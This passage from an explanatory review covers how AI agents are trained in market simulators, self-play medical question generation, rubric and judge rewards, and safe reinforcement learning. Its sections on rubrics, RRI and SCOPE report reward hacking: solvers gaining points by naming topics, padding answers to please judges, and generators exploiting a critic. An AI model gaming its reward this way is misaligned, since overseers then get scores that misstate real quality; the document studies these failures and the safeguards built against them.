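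An agent could hardly discover this law from its own trading. An effect of 0.2% is small beside daily price changes of 2%. By the same reasoning as for clinical trials, a trader would need about 800 such orders for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, which would take more than three years at one order a day. Sato and Kanazawa, by comparison, had over 100,000 orders for each stock.

### What agents learn when trading is too cheap

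Many training environments charge a flat fee instead, often 0.1% of the value of each trade. Suppose an agent expects a share to rise by 0.3%. With the flat fee, it expects to gain 0.2% on every share, so it buys as many as the rules allow. Under the square-root law with 2% volatility, its own buying would raise the price by 0.3% once it had bought 2.25% of the day's volume. For any further shares, the price increase would exceed the expected gain, even before fees.

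Abbade and Costa (2026) compared the two kinds of cost in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*. They trained five standard learning algorithms on daily data for the NASDAQ 100 stocks and kept 2025 for the final test. Their software includes the square-root law, but the experiments used the older Almgren–Chriss model, in which the impact cost per share is proportional to the order's share of daily volume.

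The TD3 algorithm, with its default settings, showed the largest difference. It traded 19% of its portfolio a day with the flat fee and 1% with impact costs, and its daily costs fell from about $200,000 to $8,000. Each simulator charged its own costs, so the fall in trading is a better comparison than the fall in costs. The return fell only from 22% to 18%, and the 22% is too high because the flat-fee simulator never charged the agent for moving prices.

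Impact costs did not always reduce trading. In a portfolio task with tuned settings, TD3 traded slightly more with them (1.77% a day) than without (1.51%). Another algorithm, PPO, still increased its average order from 1% to 2.4% of daily volume during training when its settings were not tuned. In stock trading with tuned settings, impact costs lowered PPO's return from 34% to 25% but raised TD3's from 24% to 30%, while an equal-weighted index fund returned 19%.

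These returns are weak evidence of which algorithm is best. A Sharpe ratio measured over one year has a standard error of about 1, and the ratios of the tuned stock-trading agents changed by 0.2 or less. Comparisons between agents that hold similar stocks are less noisy, but differences this small could still easily be luck. The large fall in TD3's trading is better evidence that an agent trained with a wrong cost model can learn a habit that would be ruinous in a real market.

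### Simulators in which the market responds

An impact formula gives only an average price change. It can't be used to predict whether anyone will accept an agent's offer, or how the agent's last action will affect the next few seconds of trading. To model those effects, the simulator needs other traders, or something that behaves like them.

Agent-based simulators contain a population of programmed traders. Some might trade at random, while others buy whenever the price falls below their estimate of the share's value. Market makers continuously offer both to buy and to sell, and earn the difference between the two prices. When a learning agent places an order in ABIDES, the best-known simulator of this kind, the price changes and the programmed traders respond, but only in the ways their designers wrote. Lejmi (2026) observes in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market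 Order Books* that how much an agent can learn is limited by how well the background traders imitate real trading. If the designers leave out traders who detect a large purchase and buy ahead of it, the agent will learn that it is safe to split a large purchase into small, regular orders.

*Simulating and analyzing order book data* (Huang, Lehalle and Rosenbaum, 2013) introduced queue-reactive models, which simulate queues of orders at each price instead of individual traders. New orders, cancellations and trades arrive at random, at rates that depend on the current state of the order book. Researchers estimate these rates from market data. When buyers use up the queue at the lowest selling price, the price moves up.

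In *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (2025), Espana, Hafsi and colleagues trained an agent in such a model, after first checking how the model responds to an order. Prices move in steps of one cent. If a trader buys the whole queue at the lowest selling price, the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices immediately rises by half a cent. The order book then has a probability of about 0.6 of re-forming around a higher price, which adds another half cent. The average rise is therefore 0.8 cents, of which about 0.1 cent disappears at the next event. If the trader buys only half the queue, the price does not move at once but tends to drift up later.

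The agent had to buy 25 units of stock in 10 minutes. Every 25 seconds it could buy all, half or none of the best offer. It practised about 500,000 times, equivalent to about five years of nonstop trading. In 20,000 test runs, its average extra cost over buying everything at the starting price was 0.259, compared with 0.365 for buying at a constant rate and 0.342 for the best of four other simple rules. The agent had learned to wait for good opportunities and still finish on time.

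Training and testing both took place in the same simulator, however, so the gain depends on the simulator getting the market's response right. Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, identify a weakness in that response. The original queue-reactive model contains only the present state of the queues. A large order moves the price while it is being executed, but once it is complete, the simulated market carries on as if nothing had happened. Noble and colleagues warn that a simulator that ignores the effect of its user's trades overstates profits and understates risk.

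They therefore add a running total of recent buying and selling, in which trades count for less as they age. After heavy buying, this total makes simulated sales more likely. The price then rises quickly at first and more slowly later, in line with the square-root law, and falls part of the way back after the order ends. They also replace the model's random timing with the timing of real events, which often come in bursts as competing programs race to react to the same news. The profits of two test strategies became very sensitive to the details of execution.

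This is probably the most useful of these simulators for training an agent to carry out a given order, since it reproduces the main features of traders' response. But the designers built in that response from what they already knew, so the simulator cannot be used to discover how traders would respond to something new. Noble and colleagues also designed it for shares whose minimum price step is large relative to the price, and tested it on only four American stocks, all priced at around $30.

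### Realistic trading and realistic reactions

Generative simulators learn from recorded orders the way a language model learns from text. Kawawa-Beaudan, Sood and colleagues (2026), at J.P. Morgan, trained *TradeFM* on orders for more than 9,000 American stocks. It predicts the next order from the recent history. A simulated exchange executes that order, and the model uses the new state of the market to make its next prediction.

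The main tests checked whether the simulated market resembled a real one. Real prices make extreme moves more often than a normal distribution predicts, large moves cluster in time, and past returns are almost no help in predicting the direction of the next one. TradeFM reproduced all three patterns, and its distribution of returns was two to three times closer to the real one than an older statistical model's.

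Such tests cannot show how the simulator would react to an agent. A replay of historical data would pass them perfectly because its prices are real, but it wouldn't react to the agent at all. In their one test of the reaction, Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues injected buy or sell orders for one stock at ten times the usual frequency and averaged 10 simulations. The price rose after the extra buying and fell after the extra selling, as it should, but they did not compare the size of the move with the square-root law. They suggest training trading agents in the simulator but have not yet done it.

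A generative model may also learn the wrong reaction, for the same reason that a simulator fitted to hospital records may learn the wrong effect of a drug. In market records, heavy buying often comes from traders who have good news about a company, and the price would have risen anyway. A model trained on these records may predict a similar rise when an agent buys without such news.

Small errors also accumulate as the model takes its own output as input. Bismuth, Mohl and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this problem in *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading*. They took a model trained on orders for Google's shares and added a critic, a second network that learns to tell real sequences of orders from generated ones. They then trained the model to produce sequences the critic would classify as real. On later data, this reduced the average error on a standard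 set of realism measures by 17.6%, while the same amount of extra ordinary training had no clear effect. Over 500 messages, the model's error grew 2.3-fold instead of 3.1-fold.

The error in the spread between buying and selling prices, however, grew by 34%. The critic received the stream of messages but not the order book, so it could not directly penalise this error. The spread matters a great deal in training a trading agent, because the agent pays it on every immediate purchase. Training for too long also made the simulator worse, because the model learned to exploit the critic's weaknesses. Realism peaked after 15 to 20 training steps, and by step 50 one of three test runs was 25% worse than the original model.

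Bismuth and colleagues say their method does not yet target market impact. They call a realistic response to injected orders "the missing prerequisite" for training and evaluating trading agents in such simulators. The method is also limited by its short sequences. Google's shares produced about 6 million messages a day in the test period, so 500 messages cover roughly two seconds, while a large investor may spread an order over a whole day.

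### Self-play among simulated traders

Any simulator that accepts orders from several agents allows self-play. Designers can replace the programmed traders with copies of the learner and let them trade millions of times without losing real money. The copies will adapt to one another, which traders in historical data cannot do, but the market they create may be quite unlike the real one.

The guarantee for two-player zero-sum games does not cover a market, which has many traders with different aims. For example, a pension fund that needs cash may accept a slightly low price, so both it and the buyer get what they want. Without the guarantee, separate training runs can arrive at different conventions, as the two versions of DORA did in Diplomacy.

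Copies also tend to have the same information, whereas real traders often know things that others do not. Suppose a share is worth $10.00 and a market maker offers to sell it for $10.05. The market maker gains 5 cents from an ordinary buyer but loses 25 cents to a buyer who knows that the share will soon be worth $10.30. If one buyer in five knows this, the market maker loses an average of 1 cent a share. A market maker trained only with copies that know no more than it does would never meet an informed buyer and would learn to charge too little.

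Agents that do meet informed traders often learn to stop trading, because an agent that doesn't trade can't lose money. Lejmi tried to prevent this with market makers trained on replayed orders from 417 markets on Polymarket, an exchange for bets on future events. One design trained two agents together, one to quote prices and the other to manage the risk of what the first had bought. A redesigned single agent quoted more often and lost less than the standard version, but none of the designs had a positive average result on markets kept for testing. Lejmi trained each design only once, so small differences between them are weak evidence that one is better than another.

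Since nobody knows exactly how real firms would respond, Zhu and Cai recommend testing a policy in several simulators with different plausible responses. They consider success across several simulators more informative than mastery of one. This testing still doesn't protect against a response that none of the designers imagined.

### CrashGym: experiments before a decision

A simulator can also help compare a few possible actions, which demands less of it than training a complete policy. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built *CrashGym* to measure whether simulated experiments lead to better decisions. In *CrashGym*, a language model has to protect a market that is about to crash, either by making a heavily indebted trader sell half its holdings in advance or by placing a standing offer to buy, which absorbs some of the selling. The better choice depends on how the crash would spread in that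 market.

Before deciding, the model may run experiments in a laboratory copy of the market. Lu and colleagues then try both actions in a second copy with different random events and calculate the model's regret, which is how much worse its choice scored than the better action. If the actions score −100 and −120, choosing the one that scored −120 gives a regret of 20. The units do not represent money.

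The main study used 24 new markets, with two decisions in each. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the only model that completed enough decisions for the planned comparison.

| What Luna could use | Average regret | Best action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the market | 8.88 | 30 of 48 |
| Experiments with uninformative results | 6.51 | 33 of 48 |
| Laboratory in which a trader's strategy adapts | 3.79 | 37 of 48 |
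| Laboratory in which it does not adapt | 2.66 | 44 of 48 |

Access to the adaptive laboratory reduced average regret by 57%. The 95% interval for the reduction, 1.0 to 9.5 units, excludes zero, but a stricter test gave a p-value of 0.075. In the condition in the second row, every experiment returned the same results from an unrelated market, with the measured effects set to zero. Luna still did somewhat better than with no experiments, and the difference between this condition and either real laboratory could be due to chance. Some of the laboratory's benefit may therefore come from showing Luna what a crash generally looks like.

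The simpler laboratory did at least as well as the adaptive one, even though strategies adapted in the markets where Luna's choices counted. The difference is too uncertain to show that simplicity helped, but there is no sign that the extra realism did. In an earlier set of markets, a mechanical rule that tried both actions in the laboratory and picked the better one was right in 47 of 48 cases with the simpler version and 46 with the adaptive one. Luna's experiments were less direct, because each compared one action with its own baseline instead of with the other action. The most useful experiment is probably to try both actions on the same simulated markets.

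So a simulator can be wrong about many details and still rank two actions correctly. But in CrashGym each laboratory shares nearly all its rules with the final test, so the study doesn't show that either laboratory would rank them correctly for a real market.

### Results from live trading

Live trading would show whether AI agents can make a profit, but there is too little of it to examine. Robinhood, an American broker, reported in July 2026 that customers had opened nearly 100,000 accounts in which AI agents can place orders, according to Zhu and Cai. The number of accounts is evidence of demand but doesn't measure profit.

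Zhu and Cai describe two studies with a comparison group. In one, Carlin and colleagues collected a language model's stock recommendations every day, before anyone knew how the stocks would perform. The portfolios favoured large, fast-growing companies whose shares had recently risen. They earned no statistically significant extra return over stocks with similar characteristics. This was a preliminary study of advice to households, and nobody had trained the model in a simulated market.

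The other study, by Chen and colleagues, compared hedge funds that use AI with funds that do not. The AI funds did better at first, but their advantage shrank over time, even among the earliest adopters. The results come from real money, but funds that adopted AI early may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as having better staff. The comparison also covers every use of AI, so it cannot show what simulated training contributed.

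The shrinking advantage fits the theory of performative prediction, since traders who act on a signal help to remove it. Zhu and Cai report that the signal from a method that used a language model to predict returns from news similarly weakened as ChatGPT became more widely used. Firms with the best results have good reason not to publish them, so some such agents may make money despite the lack of public evidence.

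Slow strategies are hard to test even with complete records. If an agent's true advantage over its comparison group has a Sharpe ratio of 1, researchers need about eight years of trading for an 80% chance of detecting it. At a ratio of 0.5 they need over 30 years, by which time the market will have changed. A very fast strategy with a ratio of 4 takes about six months to test, so researchers can do it in live trading before its advantage is likely to disappear.

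## Practice on documents and rewards from judges

A simulator returns a consequence for each action, such as a new price or blood pressure, though that consequence may be wrong. Another strategy is to practice on written problems without simulating consequences, and here too bad answers harm nobody. One copy of a language model, called the proposer, writes a problem, usually from a document, and another copy, the solver, tries to solve it. The score comes from an answer key, a rubric (a written list of criteria) or a model that acts as judge, as in ResidencyRL's simulated consultations.

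These methods reward the solver when its answer matches a text or satisfies a judge. They don't measure whether patients who get a treatment do better than they otherwise would have. The two standards usually agree where medical knowledge is settled, but when the text or the judge is mistaken, training rewards the solver for repeating the mistake.

### How CasePlay turns case reports into questions

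*CasePlay* (October 2026) trains a model on case reports, which are articles in which doctors describe one patient from the first symptoms to the final treatment. The researchers collected 4,281 reports published between 2020 and 2025 and discarded any that overlapped with their test questions.

Before training, the proposer extracts up to four "knowledge points" from each report. One report describes a 35-year-old woman with eosinophilic gastroenteritis and colitis, in which a type of white blood cell builds up in the gut wall. She improved on the steroid budesonide, relapsed when doctors lowered the dose, and then recovered on adalimumab. One knowledge point from this report is that a relapse at a lower dose indicates steroid dependence. The proposer reads the whole report and this point, then writes a multiple-choice question that describes the relapse and asks for the best explanation,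 along with the answer and the reasoning behind it. Each new question about a report uses the next knowledge point, so that the questions aren't all about diagnosis. Without knowledge points, 64.5% of them were.

The solver sees the question but not the report, and answers it four times. If a is the share of answers that match the key, the proposer's main reward is

1 − 2|a − 0.5|

The proposer's difficulty reward is 1 for two matches out of four, 0.5 for one or three, and 0 for none or all four. The proposer therefore learns to write questions that the solver gets right about half the time. The solver also grades each question on whether it requires combining several clues, how many steps of reasoning it takes, and whether the wrong options are plausible. Each grade has one-fifth the weight of the difficulty reward.

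After ten updates to the proposer, the solver trains on the new questions. It answers each one eight times, and each answer scores 1 if it matches the key and 0 otherwise. As in ResidencyRL, training reinforces the answers that score above average. The whole cycle runs 15 times.

The table gives average scores on seven multiple-choice tests of medicine and biology, for a model with 8 billion parameters.

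| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 41.0 |
| Imitation of worked examples | 63.1 |
| Imitation, then practice with the proposer frozen | 63.2 |
| Imitation, then practice on a fixed set of questions from a larger model | 64.1 |
| Imitation, then full CasePlay | 66.2 |

Practice added 3.1 points, compared with 22.1 from imitation. The worked examples came from a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, so the system did not teach itself from scratch. But the comparison with the frozen proposer is good evidence that questions need to get harder as the solver improves. The largest gain, from 66.0 to 72.3, was on LiveClin, a test based on patient cases. R-Zero, whose proposer invents questions without a document, scored 62.4, slightly below the starting point. The strongest rival, DARC, scored 65.0. CasePlay's average was higher on all seven tests, but the confidence intervals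 always overlapped.

Nobody checks the proposer's answer key. An ambiguous question with two defensible answers could split the solver's answers evenly and so earn the maximum reward for difficulty. The quality grades should discourage this, but they come from the solver. These grades agreed fairly well with DeepSeek-V3.2's (a correlation of 0.705), and least well on the quality of the options. Both graders are models, so the correlation doesn't show whether doctors would agree with the grades.

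*CasePlay* lists other limits. The knowledge points stay fixed throughout training, the method ignores medical images, and case reports tend to describe unusual patients. Another question about the same woman asks which drug to try next, and the answer key gives adalimumab, which is reasonable because the drug also relieved her joint symptoms. But one patient's recovery cannot show that adalimumab works better than the other listed drugs, and the solver is rewarded as if it did. *CasePlay* describes its method as a research framework that is not ready to guide clinical decisions.

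### Wrong labels in RSIMed

In *RSIMed*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to diagnose rare diseases from hospital records. They warn that no program can detect when a clinical answer key is wrong, and that wrong labels reinforce the model's own errors.

Suppose a patient has disease A but the answer key lists B. If the solver answers A all eight times, every answer scores zero and the solver learns nothing from the question. If it answers A six times and B twice, the two wrong answers score above average, and training makes them more common. The proposer starts as the same model as the solver, so it is likely to write B in the key in the same cases where the solver tends to confuse the two diseases.

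RSIMed tries to prevent this by tying each answer to a source. The proposer starts from a patient's record, writes ten search queries, and retrieves passages from a database of 57 million entries, mostly from PubMed abstracts and Wikipedia. It then writes a question and a reference answer that should follow from those passages. A validator, another copy of the model, retrieves new passages and rejects the task if they directly contradict the answer. It accepts the task if the evidence is inconclusive, because Dai and colleagues wanted to keep the tasks varied.

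Another language model, GPT-5.5, audited a sample of the accepted tasks. Excluding those it was unsure about, it rated 84.1% as valid and the rest, about one in six, as faulty.

The solver still improved. On 2,452 held-out hospital admissions, the larger model's accuracy rose from 42.1% after imitation to 51.6%. The best of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, with no special training for the task, scored 39.9%. With training only on the labelled hospital cases, accuracy reached 46.3% and then collapsed to 13.3%. With a fixed pool of 15,000 generated tasks, it reached 44.1% and then fell to 35.9%. The labelled cases used diagnoses from hospital records, so their labels were probably better than the generated ones, yet training on them led to the worst collapse. In this experiment, repeating a limited set of tasks did more harm than a minority of wrong labels.

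The full system also trained on the labelled cases and began by imitating reasoning written with the correct diagnosis already known, so this result doesn't show that a model can learn diagnosis from its own questions alone. Without the imitation stage, practice on self-written tasks raised accuracy only from 33.4% to 35.0%. The test also measures agreement with the recorded diagnosis, not whether the diagnosis helped the patient.

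### Scoring advice with a rubric

A diagnosis can be compared with a single reference answer, but good medical advice can take many forms. A rubric gives points for things that an answer should contain and deducts points for errors. The usual score is

(points for all the criteria the answer meets) / (total points for the positive criteria)

HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of 525 medical tasks, uses rubrics written by physicians. In one task, a 52-year-old woman with diabetes and high blood pressure has had chest tightness for three hours. Her troponin, a blood marker of injury to the heart muscle, has risen from 7 to 11 ng/L in two hours but is still below the limit of 12. A physician asks how to assess her risk with a standard scoring system. The rubric has two criteria:

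| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Recommends a third troponin test | +10 |
| Is overconfident in calling her risk of a major cardiac event low | −9 |

An answer that recommends the test and avoids the error scores 10/10, or 1. An answer that calls her low-risk and sends her home scores −9/10, or −0.9. An answer that recommends the test but also confidently calls her low-risk scores (10 − 9)/10, or 0.1. The untrained model in the RSIMed study scored −0.9 on this task, and a version trained on diagnosis scored 1.

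When a rubric serves as the reward, a judge model marks which criteria each answer meets. Deductions matter because a model could otherwise collect points by listing every possible test and treatment. HealthBench Professional also deducts 0.0147 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so a 4,000-character answer loses about 0.06.

The score reflects what a physician thinks the answer should contain, not whether the woman was having a heart attack. A rubric is still a much better guide than a model's general impression. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 150 examples in which an answer's length, formatting or tone could mislead a judge. Without a rubric, the models chose the better answer 36–54% of the time, about as often as by chance. With a rubric, they chose it 64–84% of the time.

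### When a model writes the rubric

Physicians have too little time to write a rubric for every practice task, so many training methods have a model write them. A model's rubric may give points to any answer that "mentions" a topic, so the solver can earn those points by naming the topic without saying anything useful about it.

In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such loopholes before training on each task. Their method, RRI, has one copy of a model write an answer that is as useless as possible but meets as many criteria as it can. Another copy writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. If the honest answer doesn't beat the useless one by at least 0.20, the model revises the task and rubric, keeping only new criteria that favour the honest answer. It makes at most two revisions, and the task then enters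 training even if the useless answer still wins.

Nearly 99% of the model-written tasks failed the initial test. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, since a rubric fails even if the honest answer wins by 0.19. But the rubrics did have real loopholes, and of the 12,147 that Dai and colleagues classified, a third involved false statements that no criterion penalised and another third depended on loose wording.

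On HealthBench Professional, ordinary training on model-written tasks and rubrics raised the larger model's score by 1.8 points from 37.4, while RRI raised it by 14.2. The adversary produced only part of the improvement. In tests on a smaller model, RRI beat ordinary training by 10.9 points, but adding the adversary to a system that already revised its tasks and rubrics gained only 2.7. The part of RRI that revises the instructions for writing tasks also receives the benchmark's scoring formula, so some of the gain may come from learning how HealthBench Professional awards points.

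### The safeguards SCOPE needed

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of training to summaries, plans, long answers and other writing, without any human-written tasks. A challenger writes a task from a Wikipedia article and other passages it retrieves. A frozen copy of the original model serves as judge and writes a rubric from the same material. The solver sees only the task and must search for the information it needs. As in CasePlay, the challenger's reward is highest when the solver's average score is 0.5.

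Kwan and colleagues added two main safeguards against high scores for poor work. The judge rejects tasks that have little to do with the source or do not clearly identify their subject, and long answers lose points. Answers of up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) keep their full rubric score. The score is multiplied by 0.525 at 1,536 tokens and by 0.05 from 2,048 on. An answer that meets 80% of the criteria in 1,536 tokens therefore earns 0.42, less than the 0.5 earned by one that meets half of them in 1,000.

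The table shows an 8-billion-parameter model's scores after three rounds. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks of open-ended tasks, graded by an outside model, GPT-5.4-mini.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 37.7 |
| Full SCOPE | 43.1 |
| Without checks on the tasks | 37.4 |
| Without the length penalty | 32.8 |

Without the checks, the challenger drifted towards generic tasks that ignored the source but still produced middling scores. When the length penalty was removed, the solver wrote longer and longer answers because the judge tended to prefer them. It shortened its reasoning to make room, and training eventually collapsed. Both weakened versions performed about as well as full SCOPE for two rounds and fell behind only in the third, so a short trial run would not have revealed the problem.

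With both safeguards, SCOPE did slightly better than training on about 9,000 curated prompts, which scored 41.5. On HealthBench, an earlier benchmark of medical conversations, its score rose from 25.9 to 28.1. The method still has no check for harmful content, and Kwan and colleagues warn that it could spread medical misinformation from one round to the next. They tested it only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

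### Is judging easier than doing?

The main argument for optimism is that a model can often judge work it could not have produced. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 is correct takes one multiplication. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that this difference between producing and judging allows a model to train a solver better than itself. The improved solver can then become the next proposer and judge.

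Rubrics appear to give medicine the same advantage, but writing them takes much of the knowledge needed to answer the question. Checking whether an answer recommends a third troponin test is much easier than realising that the woman needs one, but whoever writes the rubric has to realise it first. In SCOPE, Kwan and colleagues varied the size of the model that graded answers from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the results changed by only 0.7 points. The results fell by 2.8 points when a 4-billion-parameter model wrote the rubrics instead of one with 8 billion. The smaller model often left out specific facts from the source, so almost any answer on the right topic could pass.

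Liu and colleagues suggest that in health care, checking an answer may be harder than proposing one, the reverse of the usual case. Anyone can propose a new dose of a drug, but testing whether it saves lives may take thousands of patients.

Skills learned on checkable tasks might also carry over to tasks that are hard to check. RSIMed tested this within medicine by training its solver on diagnosis and then evaluating it on HealthBench Professional, which covers consultation, writing and research. The version trained without the imitation stage improved from 29.1 to 30.3 points, while the full version, which was the best at diagnosis, fell to 28.0. Any transfer was small, and better diagnosis did not reliably raise scores on the other tasks.

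The evidence of transfer between subjects is stronger. After RRI training on medical tasks, the larger model gained 6.6 points on a benchmark of 550 finance and legal tasks with expert-written rubrics. It may have learned to give more complete and specific answers, which would help in any profession. None of these experiments tested whether practice in mathematics improves medical judgement.

### What a judge does not know

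A model can sometimes learn from a judge's feedback what the judge itself lacks, so the opposing argument that it cannot is false when stated so broadly. The proof checker Lean has no information about which theorems are important or how to prove them. It only checks that each step follows from the rules, which is enough to confirm a proof that no mathematician has thought of. AlphaZero similarly learned to play strong chess from a program that contained only the rules.

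Liu and colleagues help explain the difference. When one model writes the questions, the answers and the feedback, all three come from the same stored knowledge, so no new information enters. But computation can make hidden information usable. The axioms of mathematics determine whether a proof is valid, and the rules of chess determine which positions are won. A program can therefore discover a great deal in these fields by working out the consequences, but nobody can work out from rules alone whether a new drug helps people with sepsis.

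Mathematics loses much of its advantage when training lacks an exact checker. Some methods reward the answer a model gives most often, and Yu and colleagues warn that this can reinforce errors the model makes consistently. They also describe a mathematics model that trained on its own answers and improved from 45.3 to 50.6 points by the third round, after which further rounds helped little or made it worse. Even with an exact checker, the practice problems can be too easy to be useful. Liu and colleagues cite a programming system whose proposer tended to write trivial problems, such as a function that returns its input unchanged. Still, Yu and colleagues found that most studies of self-play with language models concern subjects where a program can check the answers, so the method's success there is weak evidence that it will work in medicine or law.

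Documents partly answer the objection because they bring in information from outside the model. A case report records what happened to a real patient, and a medical journal may report a trial with thousands of patients. The solver can learn these results and combine them in ways that no single author did, much as offline learning can combine good decisions from different patients' records. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend that such systems keep seeking new outside sources. But documents cannot contain the result of a trial that nobody has run, and without that result a judge can only guess which treatment deserves the higher score.

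## Limited experiments on the real system

When existing documents don't contain the result of a trial, someone has to run it. Random experiments on patients are unacceptable, but an already competent policy can try a few actions whose effects are uncertain, under close control. How many it should try depends on how bad the worst result could be and how quickly someone would notice and stop it.

### A limit on average harm

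Safe reinforcement learning usually gives the agent a cost as well as a reward. The cost measures harm, such as the minutes a patient spends with dangerously low blood pressure. If J_R(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π, J_C(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the highest expected cost the designers will accept, the problem is to

maximise J_R(π) while keeping J_C(π) ≤ d

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) calls this a constrained Markov decision process. A common solution is to have the agent maximise J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d). Training raises λ when the average cost, J_C(π), is above the limit, d, and lowers it when the cost is below, so the designers don't have to guess how large the penalty for harm should be.

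However, a policy can meet this limit and still do great harm on rare occasions. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give the example of a policy that has a cost of 0 in 90 out of 100 episodes and 100 in each of the other 10. Its average cost is 10, well within a limit of 25. They therefore also measure the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, which here is 100.

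Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on simulated robots that had to reach targets while avoiding hazards, with a safety penalty limit of 25 per episode. Across nine combinations of algorithm and task, the average penalty in the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Only one combination met the limit on average, with a mean penalty of 19. Its worst tenth still averaged 139, and it earned about a ninth of the reward that the best algorithms earned on the same task. When Tetteh and Fleming tightened the constraints on tasks with many hazards, the robots stopped earning reward before their worst episodes became safe. Simulated running robots with a speed limit did much better, probably because they could often run well without breaking it. A drug that helps only at risky doses would be more like the tasks with hazards.

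Even the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes can conceal a rare disaster. Suppose one episode in 1,000 has a cost of 10,000 and the rest have a cost of zero. The average cost is still 10 and the worst tenth still averages 100, but the worst episode is 100 times as bad as before. A test of 100 episodes, the number Tetteh and Fleming ran for each trained policy, would miss the disaster about 90% of the time.

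Designers can instead limit the probability that total cost exceeds a threshold, or limit the cost of each step. A 1% ceiling on the probability of disaster would still allow this policy, which has a 0.1% chance of disaster. A limit on each step would forbid the disaster, but only if someone can tell in advance which actions lead to it. Zhao thinks limits on expected cost may be insufficient when a rare violation is severe, and suggests that doctors may need guardrails on individual actions. A limit on expected cost also applies only to the finished policy, so the agent may exceed it many times during training.

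### Shields and approved lists

A shield is a separate program that checks each action before it takes effect and replaces any action on a forbidden list with a safe one. For example, a shield on an insulin pump could stop all insulin whenever the patient's glucose is below 4 mmol/L, regardless of the dose the learning program chooses. This protects early patients as well as later ones, which a penalty cannot do. EU rules require limits on the size and number of a trading algorithm's orders, which work in the same way.

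The agent must record the action that was actually carried out. If it chose 5 units of insulin and the shield reduced the dose to zero, the later glucose readings are evidence about giving no insulin. An agent that attributed them to the 5 units would learn that a dangerous dose was harmless.

A shield's safety depends on its list of permitted or forbidden actions. If it checks each dose separately, it also needs a running total, because a series of permitted doses can be dangerous. Listing permitted actions is safer than listing forbidden ones because it excludes dangers that nobody thought of. However, it also rules out unknown treatments, so the agent can learn when to use familiar treatments but can't discover new ones.

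### Moving outward from a safe setting

Safe Bayesian optimisation lets the agent try new settings only when nearby results suggest they are safe. Suppose doctors want to find the best dose of a drug. They measure a safety score that must stay above 60, and they believe it can't change by more than 5 points per unit of dose. They start with a dose of 10, which they know is safe.

| Test | Dose | Safety score | Highest dose that must be safe |
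|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 80 | 14 |
| 2 | 14 | 75 | 17 |
| 3 | 17 | 65 | 18 |
| 4 | 18 | 61 | 18.2 |

At a dose of 10, the score is 20 points above the minimum. It would take at least 4 more units to use up that margin, so a dose of 14 must be safe. Each test extends the safe range until almost no margin is left. Real measurements are noisy, so the method fits a statistical model that estimates a range of plausible scores for each dose, and it permits a dose only if the lowest plausible score is acceptable. Among the permitted doses, it tries those that might be best and those that would extend the safe range the most. Cancer researchers do something similar when they give a few patients a low dose of a new drug and raise the dose for the next group.

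The guarantee depends on the belief about how quickly the score can change being correct. If the score fell by 10 points per unit above a dose of 14, the third test would give a patient a dose with a score of 45. The method also can't reach a better treatment on the far side of a dangerous range. It suits problems with a few adjustable settings, but a neural network has millions, far too many to explore one safe step at a time.

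### Randomising one message at a time

Exploration is easiest to justify when each mistake is trivial. *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) describes a trial of HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages inactive adults to walk. A micro-randomised trial randomises each decision instead of each person. Five times a day for six weeks, the app sent an activity suggestion with a probability of 0.6. With 37 participants, that allowed up to 7,770 random decisions. The researchers compared the number of steps people took in the next 30 minutes with and without a suggestion.

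HeartSteps could learn from only 37 people because each message has a brief effect, so the same person can provide a new comparison a few hours later. A trial that small could hardly ever show that a drug saves lives. According to *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021), the app also tailored suggestions to people's circumstances and let them turn suggestions off for up to eight hours.

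On average, a suggestion to walk added about 59 steps to the next half hour, an increase of 24%. But the effect faded, and by day 29 the researchers could no longer detect it. A shorter trial would have made the app look more useful than it was. A few more steps also don't prove that anyone became healthier. Zhao notes that trials of phone apps often measure such immediate behaviour instead of lasting health.

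HeartSteps randomised its messages at a fixed rate, so it collected data without learning during the trial. In *Personalized HeartSteps*, Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) developed a version that learns when to send them. Oralytics, an app that prompts people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth, was a larger test of live learning. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each patient used an electric toothbrush that recorded their brushing, and the program decided twice a day for 70 days whether to send a prompt.

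The program estimates how much a prompt would improve brushing in the person's present situation, and how uncertain that estimate is. It is more likely to send the prompt when the estimated probability that it would help is higher. For example, if the estimated gain were 5 seconds with a standard error of 5, the probability of a real gain would be 84%, and the basic form of this method, called Thompson sampling, would send the prompt 84% of the time. Oralytics uses a smoother version of this rule. The program experiments less as evidence accumulates. Every Sunday it updated its estimates with data from all participants, because one person's 140 decisions were too few to learn from.

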